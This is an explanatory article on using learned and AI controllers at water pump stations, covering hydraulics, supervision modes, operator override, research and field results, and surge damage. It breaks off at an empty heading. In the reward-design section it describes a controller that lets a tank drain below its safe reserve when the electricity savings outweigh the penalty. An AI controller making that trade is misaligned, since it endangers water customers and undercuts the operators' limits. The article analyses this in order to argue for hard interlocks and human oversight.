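# Autonomous control of water pump stations: failure modes, safeguards and operator override

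## How a water pump station works and who controls it

A water pump station uses pumps to lift drinking water into a tank or keep up the pressure in part of a distribution network. Until recently, the pumps ran according to fixed rules or at the direction of staff. Some utilities are now beginning to use a learned controller, which is control software that relies on a model fitted to data or trained in simulation, and not only on written rules. Whoever approves such an installation must decide whether that particular station may run under the learned controller with nobody watching. The decision depends on the pipes and tanks at least as much as on the software, because the hydraulics determine how much harm a wrong command can do and how soon.

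### From source to tap

Water from a river, reservoir or well goes through treatment and into a first storage tank. High-lift pumps near that tank push the water into the network, and booster stations further out raise its pressure again where the land climbs. Utilities divide the network into pressure zones, each with its own pumps, valves or tank to keep it within one pressure range. Engineers express pressure as head, the height of the water column that would produce it; 10 metres of head is about 1 bar, or 14 psi.

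In a zone with an open tank on a hill, the water level in the tank sets the head. A tap 30 metres below that level gets about 3 bar, minus friction losses in the pipes, whether or not a pump is running. At Eastern Municipal Water District, a Californian utility, tank elevations establish the pressure zones, and booster stations or wells fill the tanks, according to its *Potable Water Booster Pumping Station Submittal and Design Guidelines* (2023).

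The pumps are usually centrifugal. An electric motor spins an impeller, which flings the water outwards and raises its pressure. A station has one or more duty pumps for daily work and a standby pump that can replace any of them. Some stations also have variable-speed drives, which change a pump's speed by changing the frequency of the current to its motor. Utilities disagree about how widely to use them. The US Department of the Army's *Water Supply* (1992), an archived manual, allows them only for larger pumps and after an economic analysis. Eastern Municipal Water District prefers constant speed unless hydraulic conditions vary too much, while the City of Seattle's *Chapter 11 Pump Stations* recommends drives wherever they are feasible. With constant-speed pumps, a learned controller can choose only which pumps run and when. A drive also lets it choose from a continuous range of speeds,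 but a pump that turns too slowly to overcome the lift delivers no water even though its motor is running.

Each pump has a check valve on its outlet side, which lets water flow only one way. Without it, water in the pipe would run back down through the pump during a power cut. Staff can close a second valve beyond it to isolate the pump for repair. A long pipe called the main then carries the water to the tank. Every automatic decision depends on readings from level sensors, pressure sensors and flow meters.

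### The example station

The example station is an invented site with two duty pumps and a third on standby. The duty pumps together deliver 200 litres per second (L/s) at 60 m of head. Of that head, 57 m is static lift, the difference in height between the water the pumps draw from and the water in the tank, and 3 m is friction in 3 km of 600 mm main. The tank is 8 m deep with an area of 500 m², so it holds 4,000 m³, or 500 m³ per metre of depth. Customers draw 120 L/s on average, 200 L/s at peak and 40 L/s at night.

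This station is an ordinary size, with a flow of about 3,170 US gallons per minute. Eastern Municipal Water District suggests two duty pumps and one standby for flows between 1,000 and 4,000 gallons per minute. The City of Seattle runs 31 drinking-water stations with capacities from 110 to 38,200 gallons per minute.

At full flow, the invented pumps put about 118 kW into the water, not counting losses in the pumps and motors. This flow is just enough to meet peak demand. With both pumps running, a whole day's supply of 10,368 m³ takes 14.4 hours to pump, so they can stand idle for the other 9.6 hours. Any controller at this station can mainly decide when those idle hours fall.

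### The layers of control

A station's controls are layered, and the lowest layer provides protection without instructions from the software above it. For motors above 50 horsepower, Eastern Municipal Water District requires thermal sensors in the windings that open the motor's control circuit at 135 °C. The starters also have overload and phase-loss protection. An alarm condition at the starter shuts off the motor and lights a lamp, and the alarm stays on until someone resets it by hand. Engineers call such a device an interlock, meaning fixed logic or wiring that blocks or stops an action at a set limit, regardless of the controller's commands. Automatic cutoffs can also protect the network. The Commonwealth of Virginia requires booster pumps to have an automatic cutoff or a regulating valve that keeps the pressure in the suction line from dropping below 10 psi.

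The programmable logic controller (PLC) is an on-site industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the pumps according to fixed rules, such as "start at this tank level". It can also control the order of steps, for example by opening a discharge valve only once the pump is up to speed.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) sends measurements and alarms from the site to a control room and carries commands back. Utilities differ in how much their pumps depend on this link. At Eastern Municipal Water District, each motor starter has a switch marked Hand, Off and Auto, and in Auto the pump takes its start and stop signals from the district's telemetry system. If the telemetry unit on site fails, the pumps run only under manual control. At the invented example station, the PLC holds the start and stop levels itself, so if the link fails, the pumps keep working but the control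 room cannot monitor them. The City of Seattle requires batteries that can power the SCADA panel and instruments for at least four hours of a power cut, so that staff can still monitor a station whose pumps have stopped.

Control room operators are another layer of control. They change setpoints, which are the target values a controller maintains, such as a pressure or tank level. They also send a crew when they can't deal with a problem from the control room. The newest layer is optimising software, which includes learned controllers. It sits above or alongside the operators and calculates a pumping schedule from tank levels, expected demand and electricity prices.

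*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, sorts uses of AI by a similar stack, from field devices through PLCs and SCADA to business networks. In its examples for SCADA and site-wide supervision, the AI produces an alert, a maintenance forecast or a recommendation to an operator. A learned controller that sends pump commands to the PLC goes further, because no person has to act on its output before the pumps respond. Its commands still pass through the PLC and the wiring, where limits will hold if someone has put them in place.

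### An ordinary day under level rules

Level-based control starts the pumps when the tank falls to a low level and stops them when it reaches a high one. Suppose the PLC at the example station starts both pumps at 4 m and stops them at 7 m. Without this gap, the pumps would switch on and off continually, which wears out motors. For the same reason, the Illinois Pollution Control Board and the Commonwealth of Virginia require a gap between the start and cutoff pressures of booster pumps that are controlled by pressure instead of tank level.

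Suppose also that customers draw 40 L/s from 23:00 to 05:00, 200 L/s from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 17:00 to 20:00, and 120 L/s at all other times. The water level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus demand, divided by the area of the tank. At night with both pumps on, a surplus of 160 L/s raises the level by 1.15 m an hour, and at peak demand with both pumps off, the level falls by 1.44 m an hour. The invented day runs as follows.

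| Time | Event | Tank level |
|---|---|---|
| 00:06 | Pumps stop at the high level | 7.0 m |
| 05:00 | Demand starts to rise; pumps still off | 5.6 m |
| 06:50 | Pumps start at the low level | 4.0 m |
| 07:00–10:00 | Morning peak; inflow equals demand | 4.1 m |
| 15:03 | Pumps stop | 7.0 m |
| 17:00 | Evening peak begins; pumps off | 5.3 m |
| 17:55 | Pumps start; inflow equals demand until 20:00 | 4.0 m |
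| 23:00 | Night demand begins; pumps running | 5.7 m |
| 00:06 | Pumps stop and the cycle repeats | 7.0 m |

The pump starts twice a day without any action by an operator. But the control rule ignores the time of day, so it leaves the tank near its lowest working level during both demand peaks, when a pump failure would do the most harm.

Operators manage a station better when they can anticipate peak demand. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) provides three years of minute-by-minute records from a utility run by human operators, partly so that researchers can train software on them. Four constant-speed pumps of different sizes feed 16,000 m³ of storage about 47 m above the station, and usually only one pump runs at a time. The operators fill the tanks before consumption peaks, then let the level fall through the day so that fresh water replaces old. They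 keep the water at least 3 m deep, out of a possible 10 m, as a reserve for unexpected events. They also generally use each pump at most once a day to reduce wear.

An operator at the example station could imitate them by starting both pumps by hand at 05:00. The tank level would then be 6.7 m instead of 4.1 m at the start of the morning peak, enough to meet peak demand for 4 hours 41 minutes instead of 2 hours 50 minutes.

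The rule handles the repetitive work of starting pumps, but that is a small part of the job. An operator also swaps duty and standby pumps to even out wear, takes pumps out of service for repair, raises the start level before a heatwave, and questions a level reading that has not moved for an hour. Someone has to notice when the assumptions behind the rule no longer hold. People also choose the two levels. At Eastern Municipal Water District, for example, the design engineer presents a control strategy with recommended initial setpoints to operations staff before a station starts up.

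### Automatic, unattended, remotely supervised, unsupervised

People use these words loosely, and a claim about one of them can easily pass for a claim about another.

A station is automatic if equipment makes the routine decisions to start and stop the pumps. The example station would be automatic under its level rule even with a caretaker in the building. A station is unattended if no staff are on site, even if an operator 40 km away starts each pump by remote control. It is remotely supervised if someone elsewhere monitors its measurements through SCADA and can intervene, and unsupervised if nobody monitors them.

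Regulators have long dealt with automatic and unattended pump stations, where signalling equipment does some of the work of on-site staff. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic and Remote-Controlled Stations* requires a remote-controlled station to have signalling equipment "of proven performance", and an automatic station to report by itself when it goes out of service, unless the state agency approves otherwise. The State of Connecticut recommends drinking water and toilets for stations where staff spend extended periods, and automatic signalling for automatic stations. As early as 1992, the Department of the Army accepted minimal monitoring where operators were present but called for substantial monitoring and alarms at remote stations without them.

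However, an alarm is a weaker safeguard than a person watching. Suppose nobody watches the example station's screen at night, but an alarm wakes an on-call worker if the tank level falls below 3 m. The station is unsupervised but has an alarm. The worker learns of a problem only after it crosses a limit that someone set in advance, and only if the level sensor is working.

This arrangement is often tolerable with a fixed rule. Anyone who knows the two levels and whether the tank is filling or emptying can tell what the pumps should be doing, and an engineer can list most of the ways the rule might fail. A learned controller may give different commands at the same tank level on different days, for reasons that do not appear on the screen. The new element is therefore the use of a learned controller at a station with no one there to watch it, since automatic pumps and unstaffed stations already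 existed.

### Three modes of operation

A utility can run a learned controller in advisory, supervised or unsupervised mode. In advisory mode, the software only recommends actions. At 05:00 at the example station, a message in the control room proposes starting both pumps and predicts a level of 6.7 m by 07:00, but the pumps stay off until the operator gives the command. In supervised mode, the software sends the command itself while the operator watches the level, ready to intervene if it does not rise. In unsupervised mode, the software sends the command and nobody monitors the result. If someone has left a valve shut on the main, nobody finds out until an alarm sounds or a customer notices a problem.

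CISA and its partners also distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. They urge caution with active systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", and they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. Supervised and unsupervised operation both count as active, so this distinction alone does not determine how closely the person has to watch.

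Supervision can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. A staffing plan may assign one operator to forty stations overnight and list them all as supervised, but if nobody has opened a station's screen since midnight, that station has been unsupervised since then.

In any of the three modes, a utility can keep an operator override, which lets a person stop the learned controller and command the pumps by other means. The utility also needs a fallback control, the simple automatic or manual control that takes over when the learned controller is stopped. At the example station, the obvious candidate is the level rule with its 4 m and 7 m thresholds.

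### Stations with a tank and stations without

The response time available is the time between a fault and the harm it causes. At a tank-fed station, it depends mainly on how much water or empty space is left in the tank.

At the example station, the figure varies with the hour and the kind of fault. If both pumps fail in the evening peak with the tank at 4 m, its 2,000 m³ will last 2 hours 47 minutes at 200 L/s. The level will drop to 3 m in 42 minutes, which matters if the utility wants to keep that much in reserve, as the operators in the records of Donâncio and colleagues do. Just after midnight, with the tank at 7 m, pumps that fail to restart will leave it empty by about 09:40. If the pumps fail to stop, they will fill the last metre in 52 minutes and then spill treated water.

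A tank can also make a fault harder to notice. If one of the two duty pumps stops during a peak, the water level falls by about 0.7 m an hour, and a busy operator may attribute the drop to heavy demand.

Some stations have no such buffer. In a direct-pumped zone, the pumps push water straight into the pipes that serve customers, so their output has to match demand from moment to moment. Without its tank, the example station would have to follow demand from 40 to 200 L/s and back every day, and any error in pump speed would cause too much or too little pressure at the tap. In Seattle, most of the drinking-water stations pump to storage, two draw from well fields, and the rest deliver directly to customers. The city aims for at least 30 psi (about 21 m of head) at customers' meters in the peak hour and at least 20 psi in normal operation, so a direct-pumping station has little room for a wrong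 setpoint.

Regulators and utilities try to restore some storage. The Illinois Pollution Control Board requires adequate pressure in a boosted zone even when the booster station is not operating. If the pressure would otherwise be inadequate, the utility must add elevated storage or a hydropneumatic tank, a closed vessel in which compressed air pushes the water out. Eastern Municipal Water District considers closed pressurised systems undesirable, partly because of operational difficulties, and requires open tanks for new developments.

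A hydropneumatic tank can supply water for far less time than an open tank on a hill. If the tankless version of the example station had a hydropneumatic tank with 10 m³ of usable water (an invented figure), it would run out in 50 seconds at peak demand. An operator looking at the right screen might do something useful in that time, but an on-call worker asleep at home could not. At the tank-fed station, the same worker might well arrive before the water ran out. Even remote supervision may be too slow for the direct-pumped zone, so protection has to come from equipment on the site.

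## What a learned controller does and how well it has performed

At the example station, a learned controller saves money mainly by choosing pumping hours better than the level rule does. Each choice affects later ones, because running the pumps now leaves less room in the tank for cheap pumping tonight, while keeping them off leaves less water for the evening peak. Engineers call this a sequential decision problem, in which software repeatedly reads the condition of the system, takes an action and receives a score for the result.

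### State, action and reward

The state is everything the software takes into account when it decides. At the example station, it would include the tank level, the current demand, the time of day and the price of electricity. The action is a choice between running no pump, one pump or both, or a choice of speed if the pumps have variable-speed drives. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. It typically counts the electricity bill as a loss and subtracts penalties for results the utility wants to avoid:

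reward = −(energy used × price) − (penalty rate × time outside the limits)

The controller is trained to maximize its total reward over a day or longer, so it may perform worse in one hour to do better in later ones.

Writing the reward takes more judgement than its formula suggests. Donâncio and colleagues wrote one for the utility whose three years of records they published. It favours efficient pumps, discourages switching and encourages spreading the work between pumps. Once a minute, their controller chooses one of four pumps or no pump. Its state also includes the month, the previous action, how long each pump has run that day, and whether the water level has yet dropped below 6 m, a sign that fresh water is replacing old.

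It also contains a penalty for a low tank, which rises from zero at a water depth of 3 m towards 10 points at 2 m. The energy term never exceeds 1 point, so no gain in efficiency could offset the penalty for a 1 m shortfall. But a 5 cm shortfall adds a penalty of only half a point, which the other terms can outweigh.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose the example station pays $0.30 per kWh from 17:00 to 20:00 and $0.10 at other times, and the tank holds 6 m of water at 17:00. The utility wants to keep at least 3 m, so its engineers set a penalty of $20 for each hour below that level. These figures are invented.

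Running both pumps through the evening peak uses 471 kWh and holds the level at 6 m, because inflow equals demand. If the pumps stand idle until 20:00 and make up the volume later, the level falls to 1.7 m and stays below 3 m for about 3.2 hours. The table gives the reward for each choice, counting only the 471 kWh that can be shifted to later hours.

| Evening price per kWh | Penalty per hour below 3 m | Reward for pumping in the peak | Reward for waiting | Controller's choice |
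|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $20 | −$141 | −$111 | Wait |
| $0.30 | $50 | −$141 | −$208 | Pump |
| $0.60 | $50 | −$283 | −$208 | Wait |

In the first row, waiting saves $94 on electricity and incurs $64 in penalties, so the controller lets the tank drain. If the pumps then failed to start at 20:00, the remaining 840 m³ would last less than two hours at average demand. A penalty of $50 reverses the choice, but if the evening price rises above about $0.44 per kWh, the savings again exceed the penalties and the controller lets the tank drain.

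If the engineers raised the penalty to $10,000 an hour, the controller would avoid any shortfall it could predict. It might still cause one it failed to predict, because during operation the penalty affects decisions only through the software's estimate of what will happen next. A true limit has to hold regardless of the reward. It can be enforced by an interlock or by a rule-based checker, which is software that compares each proposed action with written rules and replaces any action that breaks them.

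### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Over many simulated days, it tries different actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. After training, it can pick an action almost at once because it does not have to search through possible schedules.

A controller can't safely learn by trial and error on working pumps. Donâncio and colleagues point out that random experiments conflict with the need to avoid frequent switching and can take the system into states that break its safety constraints. Developers therefore train the controller on a simulator, old operating records or both. In Donâncio and colleagues' testbed, the trained policies control only a simulated version of the station.

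In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement-learning controller that decides which pumps are on in a simulated town network. Over 20 test runs, it scored better on meeting demand and avoiding tank overflow than the network's default level rules, and its results varied little from run to run. The reward covers only the share of demand met and the risk of overflow. Electricity costs nothing in this simulation, so the result is evidence about reliability but does not support any claim of energy savings. They also warn that strong performance in their simulations does not guarantee the same in real deployments.

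*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes money in the reward. The team, from the software company Autodesk, followed earlier work such as a 2020 study by Hajgató and colleagues, who trained a controller to set pump speeds from live pressure readings. Patel and colleagues used a utility's records from 2019 to 2023 to simulate six tanks and six pump or valve stations, then tested their controllers on 330 cases drawn from those records.

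A version of the controller scored only on tank levels broke the level limits 93% less often than the utility's own operation had, but its pumping cost 1.1% more. A second version, with a weight of 0.7 on tank levels and 0.3 on energy cost, broke the limits 87% less often and cost 0.2% less. The controller's results came from simulated days and the utility's from recorded ones, so part of the improvement may come from the simulator.

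That controller could also change its settings every 15 minutes, which Patel and colleagues considered too abrupt for pumps and valves. When they allowed a change only every two hours, the controller reduced violations by 60% in a further 40 test cases, down from 80%. A utility that wants to protect its pumps from frequent switching should therefore ask for results from tests with the same restriction.

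### Model predictive control

Model predictive control predicts the tank levels for a period such as the next 24 hours and searches for the cheapest schedule that keeps every predicted level within stated limits. It carries out only the first step of that schedule, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. In its basic form, this method rules out any schedule that breaks a limit, however much money the schedule would save. On the invented evening above, it would reject the plan to wait, whatever the electricity price.

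But the limits apply to predicted levels, which can be wrong. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that plans for every error within an assumed range instead of relying on a single forecast. The team tested it on a simplified model of the network in Randers, a Danish city of about 64,000 people, where two pump stations supply three tanks. The tanks had to stay between half full and full. The team ran 100 simulated days with errors of increasing severity and counted how often a tank level went outside these limits.

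| Errors in the simulation | Violations, ordinary predictive control | Violations, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors, varying at random | 391 | 0 |
| Model errors, always at their worst | 2,266 | 0 |
| Model and demand errors, large and one-sided | 2,214 | 17 |
| Model and demand errors, always at their worst | 2,298 | 2,068 |

With the mildest errors, the robust version cost €421 a day, about 9% more than the ordinary one, because it kept the tank levels away from their limits as a safety margin. A simpler method that narrows the permitted range by a fixed amount also avoided all violations here and cost €408 a day. The robust version's added complexity was worthwhile only when the errors were large and pushed the two tank levels in opposite directions.

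The last two rows matter most to anyone who approves an installation. The pumps in those tests did not always have enough capacity to correct the errors, so at times no schedule could satisfy every limit. The software still had to return an answer, so Ürkmez and colleagues let it break the limits in exchange for a penalty. When no schedule satisfies every limit, predictive control can therefore make the same trade-off that reinforcement learning always makes. The zeros in the table also depend on the assumed range of errors, because the simulation drew its errors from that range. A burst main or a stuck level sensor could easily cause an error outside it.

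### Language models that set goals

A large language model can use information that the other controllers cannot, such as an events calendar or a written instruction from the fire service. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting such a model command pumps directly, because it may propose physically impossible actions, choose a mediocre schedule, or take too long to answer.

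In this design, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads descriptions of local events and estimates demand up to six hours ahead on a five-level scale. A small neural network, trained in simulation, combines that estimate with pressure readings to set the pump speeds and valves. The network learns the limits of 20 and 100 psi through penalties in training, so the language model gives it more information but adds no safeguard.

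Wen and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, on a standard test network with 97 nodes. Pressure exceeded the upper limit in 7.6% of readings, compared with 19.6% for a similar neural network without the language model. It fell below the lower limit in 15.0% of readings, compared with 17.7%. The forecasts apparently helped, but a utility with a 20 psi minimum like Seattle's could not accept either low-pressure figure.

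Under the simple rule in the same test, pressure fell below the lower limit in only 3.1% of readings, because the pumps ran far too hard and kept pressure above 100 psi in 93% of readings. The large energy savings compared with this rule therefore mean little. The energy results are also doubtful because the paper gives both 0.85 and 0.34 MWh per hour for the same controller.

The test also made the language model's task easier than it would be in a real town. GPT-4o wrote the event descriptions after seeing the demand records, and the forecaster then used those descriptions to estimate demand. A real calendar would contain less information about demand.

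### Results from working pumps

Most of the field evidence concerns predictive control in the Netherlands. The main product there is OPIR, from the engineering firm DHV (now Royal HaskoningDHV). It forecasts demand for the next 48 hours and calculates how much water to produce to keep storage tanks within set levels. It counts as a learned controller because it derives its forecast from measured demand, although it is much simpler than a neural network trained by trial and error.

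Bakker, Verberk and colleagues compared OPIR with level-based control at five Dutch water systems in the first half of 2011 (*Higher energy efficiency and better water quality*). The systems served between 30,000 and 290,000 people. Each ran for one week under OPIR and one week under level control. Level control otherwise stayed in place as a back-up in case the predictive software failed. The journal version, *Better water quality and higher energy efficiency* (Bakker and Vreeburg, 2013), reports that predictive control used 1.0–5.3% less energy and cut energy costs by 1.7–7.4%. The water was also clearer, with turbidity 12–28% lower, because a steady flow disturbs the treatment filters less.

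Costs fell more than energy use because more of the pumping took place when electricity was cheaper. The share of energy bought at the high tariff dropped by 0.7–9.1 percentage points. OPIR did not control the pumps that delivered straight to customers, because these had to respond to pressure. In one system, it influenced only 26% of the energy used. Counting only the energy OPIR could influence, the cost savings were 4.3–9.2%.

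These are the most useful figures available for a station like the example, but each method was tested for only a week. At two of the five systems, fine weather raised demand by 7% and 14% during the week of level control, which made the comparison less fair. The lead author worked for DHV, the company that sold the software.

A later case at Poznań in Poland showed a larger saving. *Advanced control of a water supply system*, by Bakker, Rajewicz and colleagues, reports that energy costs were 11.5% lower during three weeks of advanced control in November 2012 than during three weeks of conventional control in November 2011. Forecasting demand and smoothing the flow through the treatment works cut energy costs in that part of the system by only 2.7%. Most of the saving came from lowering the pressure at the pumps by 29%, which also reduced leakage.

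The operators had kept the pressure high because they had little information about pressure elsewhere in the network. Nine new measuring points showed how much of that pressure was unnecessary. A utility could get some of the saving by installing the same sensors and lowering the setpoint by hand. The team estimated much of the energy saving with formulas because it had no real-time energy readings.

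Vendors tend to quote higher figures than the Dutch trial found. The Global Infrastructure Hub (2020), whose page on water-network AI lists a contact at Royal HaskoningDHV, credits OPIR with energy-efficiency gains of 5–10%. SUEZ claims that its product cut energy use at Scottish Water by an average of 10% (Envirotec, *Energy management system boosts utility’s energy and environmental efficiency*, 2023). SUEZ describes the product as helping operators run pumps efficiently, so the result may depend on the operators as well as the software.

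WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes RLTune, a commercial reinforcement learning tool that the start-up RLCore launched in 2026. The software runs on top of a plant's existing control system and learns from a year or two of operating records. It can then adjust pumps, chemical doses and air blowers by itself, more often than a person would have time to.

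Operators can switch to manual control at any time. RLCore's chief executive gives the example of a football game, when the operator knows that demand will rise but the software does not predict it. The software does not learn directly from what the operator does after taking over, so staff may have to step in again at the next game. The company expects one customer to save 15–20% on a monthly power bill of about $250,000. This estimate comes from the company's own simulation, and the chief executive gave it while discussing aeration, not pumping. Field data were still two months away.

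The research centre Eurecat says its reinforcement-learning system is running at Amsterdam's main wastewater plant. This is also a developer's claim, and treating sewage is a different task from keeping drinking water under pressure.

### How common closed-loop control is

Control is closed-loop when the software's commands reach the pumps without a person approving each one. The Netherlands adopted closed-loop control early. Predictive models controlled 57% of all the water supplied there in 2012, Bakker, Rajewicz and colleagues report. The utility Vitens first used OPIR in January 2002 and plans to use it at all 94 of its production plants, according to the International Water Association's *The Aquasuite OPIR tool*.

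By 2011, Dutch systems with either predictive or level-based control were also running unmanned, although staff may still have monitored them from a control room.

Large utilities in the United States have been slower to adopt AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) reports a survey of utilities that each served at least 100,000 people. Of the 366 invited, 49 gave valid answers, and 12 of those (24%) had used some form of AI. None reported a fully integrated application in continuous use. The low response rate leaves a wide margin of error, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the share has probably grown.

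Atalayar's more recent headline, *67% of the water sector already uses AI to reduce leaks*, gives a much higher figure, but it covers uses such as finding leaks and planning infrastructure. A utility can use AI for both while its pumps still follow a level rule.

A utility considering predictive control can therefore ask Dutch operators about their two decades of experience with it. The published performance figures described here for reinforcement learning and language models on drinking-water pumps all come from simulation. A vendor offering such a controller should be able to name a comparable station where it already runs and show metered results from before and after installation.

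### What the saving is worth

Lifting a cubic metre of water by 60 m takes about 0.16 kWh, or 0.22 kWh if the pumps and motors are 75% efficient overall. The example station moves 10,368 m³ on an average day, so it uses about 2,260 kWh. At an assumed price of $0.12 per kWh, its electricity costs about $99,000 a year. A 10% saving would be worth about $9,900 a year, or $27 a day. Cost savings of 1.7–7.4%, the range in the Dutch trial, would be worth about $1,700 to $7,300 a year.

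Even the 10% saving looks optimistic for this station if it has to come from using less energy. Static lift is 57 m of the 60 m of head, and no schedule can reduce it. Friction loss varies roughly with the square of the flow. If variable-speed drives let the pumps run all day at 120 L/s, it would drop from 3 m to about 1.1 m, which would save about 3% of the energy, provided the pumps were as efficient at the lower flow.

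The rest of the saving would have to come from running the pumps closer to their best efficiency or buying more electricity in cheap hours. Buying in cheap hours means drawing the tank down during expensive hours, which often coincide with peak demand. The lower tank level would leave less time to respond if a pump failed.

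## Hydraulic damage a pump controller can cause

Some commands do harm by themselves, whereas a low tank does harm only if something else goes wrong. The level rule at the example station stops both pumps twice a day. If they stop too abruptly, the water column in the main can break within seconds. Other permitted commands wear out pumps, weaken pipes or let water go stale, and the damage may take years to appear.

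### Stopping the flow too fast

The main at the example station holds about 850 tonnes of water moving at 0.71 m/s. When the pumps stop, the water beside them slows first, while the water further up the hill keeps moving. The column stretches and its pressure falls. This drop in pressure travels up the main as a wave at nearly the speed of sound, which engineers call surge or water hammer. The Joukowsky formula gives its size when the velocity changes suddenly:

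ΔH = aΔV/g

Here ΔH is the change in head, a is the wave speed, ΔV is the change in water velocity and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². *Pressure drop in pipelines due to pump trip event* (Stokes, Miller and Hocking, 2016) gives a wave speed of around 1,000 m/s in a steel pipe. At 1,100 m/s, a sudden stop at the example station changes the head by up to 79 m. The head at the pumps is normally 60 m, so a drop of 79 m would leave −19 m. Cold water turns to vapour at about −10 m, so the water column would break before the pressure fell that far.

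What counts as sudden depends on the length of the pipe. The wave takes 2L/a, or about 5.5 seconds, to travel up the 3 km main and back from the tank, and its return raises the pressure at the pumps again. A stop that takes less time than this produces the full drop. If the flow falls evenly over a longer time T, a different formula gives an upper estimate:

ΔH = 2LΔV/(gT)

With a steady 60-second ramp, the change is only about 7 m.

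The pumps' inertia reduces the 79 m figure, but only slightly on a long main, because the impellers and motors keep turning for a moment after the current stops. *Water Hammer in Pumped Sewer Mains*, a design guide whose physics also applies to drinking water, estimates the run-down time by dividing the energy stored in the rotating parts by the pump's power. For the invented pumps, assuming 1,450 revolutions per minute and 80% efficiency, this gives about a third of a second, which a heavy flywheel would lengthen.

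Water can also keep flowing through a stationary pump. If the pressure at the outlet falls below the pressure at the inlet, the check valve stays open and the moving column draws water through the impeller. At the example station, this flow would limit the pressure drop beside the pumps to roughly 60 m. A valve that slammed shut at the outlet would stop the flow and cause the full 79 m drop.

But 60 m is still too much for the pipe on the hill. Where the main lies 45 m above the pumps, its normal pressure is only about 13 m of head. The design guide warns that vapour can form at points more than 10 m above the water the pumps draw from, and most of this main is higher than that. A surge study must cover the pipe's whole profile, because a safe reading at the station is little evidence that the pressure on the hill is safe.

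Stopping the pumps a few minutes apart would help. One pump running alone delivers about 107 L/s, so the formula would give a drop of 42 m even if it stopped instantly. Starting a pump causes less trouble because a running centrifugal pump damps the wave, and most bursts happen when pumps shut down, according to the design guide. No operator could react to a surge in time, so the limit on how fast the flow may change has to be in place before the command arrives.

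### When the column breaks

Once the pressure falls to the vapour pressure of water, a cavity opens in the pipe, often at a high point or where the slope changes. *Water hammer with column separation* (Bergant, Simpson and Tijsseling, 2004) describes how the near-vacuum slows the columns of water on either side until they reverse, close the gap and collide, which makes the pressure jump almost instantly. The cavity may open and collapse many times during a single event.

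The collision can produce more pressure than the Joukowsky formula predicts. Walters's *Can You Trust the Joukowsky Equation for Waterhammer?* describes an experiment on a 102 m copper tube in which the formula predicted a peak of 171 m of head, but the pressure reached about 235 m after a vapour cavity collapsed. Walters's company sells surge-simulation software, but the measurements came from an independent laboratory study, and he concedes that even the best simulations are unreliable once cavities form.

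Trapped air also makes surge pressures harder to predict. Small air pockets can amplify a surge, although large ones can cushion it. Pockets grow at high points in the pipe when the flow is too weak to flush them out. *Water Hammer in Pumped Sewer Mains* warns that standard simulations often underestimate the maximum pressure because they ignore this air.

A well-designed main should survive an occasional sudden pump stop, since a power cut can cause one, but a controller that causes one every day could still damage it. *Water Hammer in Pumped Sewer Mains* notes that designers accept higher loads from rare events such as power cuts than from frequent ones, because the damage from repeated loads accumulates.

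### Running too slowly

A drive can avoid most of the surge by slowing the pumps gently, but if it runs them too slowly, no water reaches the tank. The greatest head a centrifugal pump can produce, which it reaches when no water is flowing, is proportional to the square of its speed. Suppose the pumps at the example station produce 75 m at full speed with no flow. To lift any water the 57 m to the tank, they must run at more than √(57/75), or about 87%, of full speed.

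At the example station, reducing pump speed by 20% would stop delivery altogether. Many people expect flow to fall in proportion to speed because of the affinity laws, under which flow varies with speed, head with the square of speed and power with the cube. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pumping Systems Tip Sheet #11* (2007) calculates that the same 20% reduction cuts power by about 50%, but only in a system with no static lift.

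The table assumes that the head falls smoothly from 75 m at zero flow to 60 m at 200 L/s.

| Pump speed | Flow predicted by the affinity laws | Flow reaching the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 L/s | 200 L/s |
| 95% | 190 L/s | 154 L/s |
| 90% | 180 L/s | 91 L/s |
| 88% | 176 L/s | 49 L/s |
| 87% | 174 L/s | 0 L/s |

The cubic rule also overstates savings on energy costs. It predicts that half the flow needs an eighth of the power, which would cut the energy used per cubic metre by 75%. At the example station, where static lift makes up most of the head, the actual saving would be about 4% at best. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Variable Speed Pumping* (2004) describes applying the affinity laws to such systems as a common mistake.

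The minimum speed also changes with the lift. If the water level in the tank rises 2 m relative to the water the pumps draw from, the lift becomes 59 m and the minimum speed rises to almost 89%. If a controller had learned to hold 88% because that speed used to work, the pumps would then deliver no water.

If a pump runs with no flow, the motor's power heats the water inside it. For example, 20 kW going into 100 litres of trapped water (illustrative figures) would raise its temperature by about 3 °C a minute. The danger is greatest if the inlet valve is also shut, because the expanding water cannot escape. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) describes pumps that exploded after running with both valves closed, including some handling very pure water.

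A trickle of flow prevents rapid overheating but can still damage a pump. When flow falls below the pump's stable minimum, the water churns and makes the shaft vibrate. A rule of thumb from the trade magazine Pumps and Systems is that flow should be at least 50% of the flow at which the pump is most efficient. If the example pumps are most efficient at their normal duty, their useful range by this rule is only about 90–100% of full speed.

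This narrow range also means that a simple speed ramp stops the flow too quickly. The 7 m surge figure applies if the flow falls evenly over 60 seconds, but a drive normally reduces the speed evenly. At the example station, the pumps would fall below 87% speed in less than 8 seconds. The water's momentum would keep it moving for longer, but the flow would still stop after about 19 seconds and the head would drop by about 24 m, according to a calculation that treats the water column as a solid mass. An engineer who approves a "60-second ramp" should check whether the 60 seconds refers to the pump speed or the flow.

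### Pressure low enough to let groundwater in

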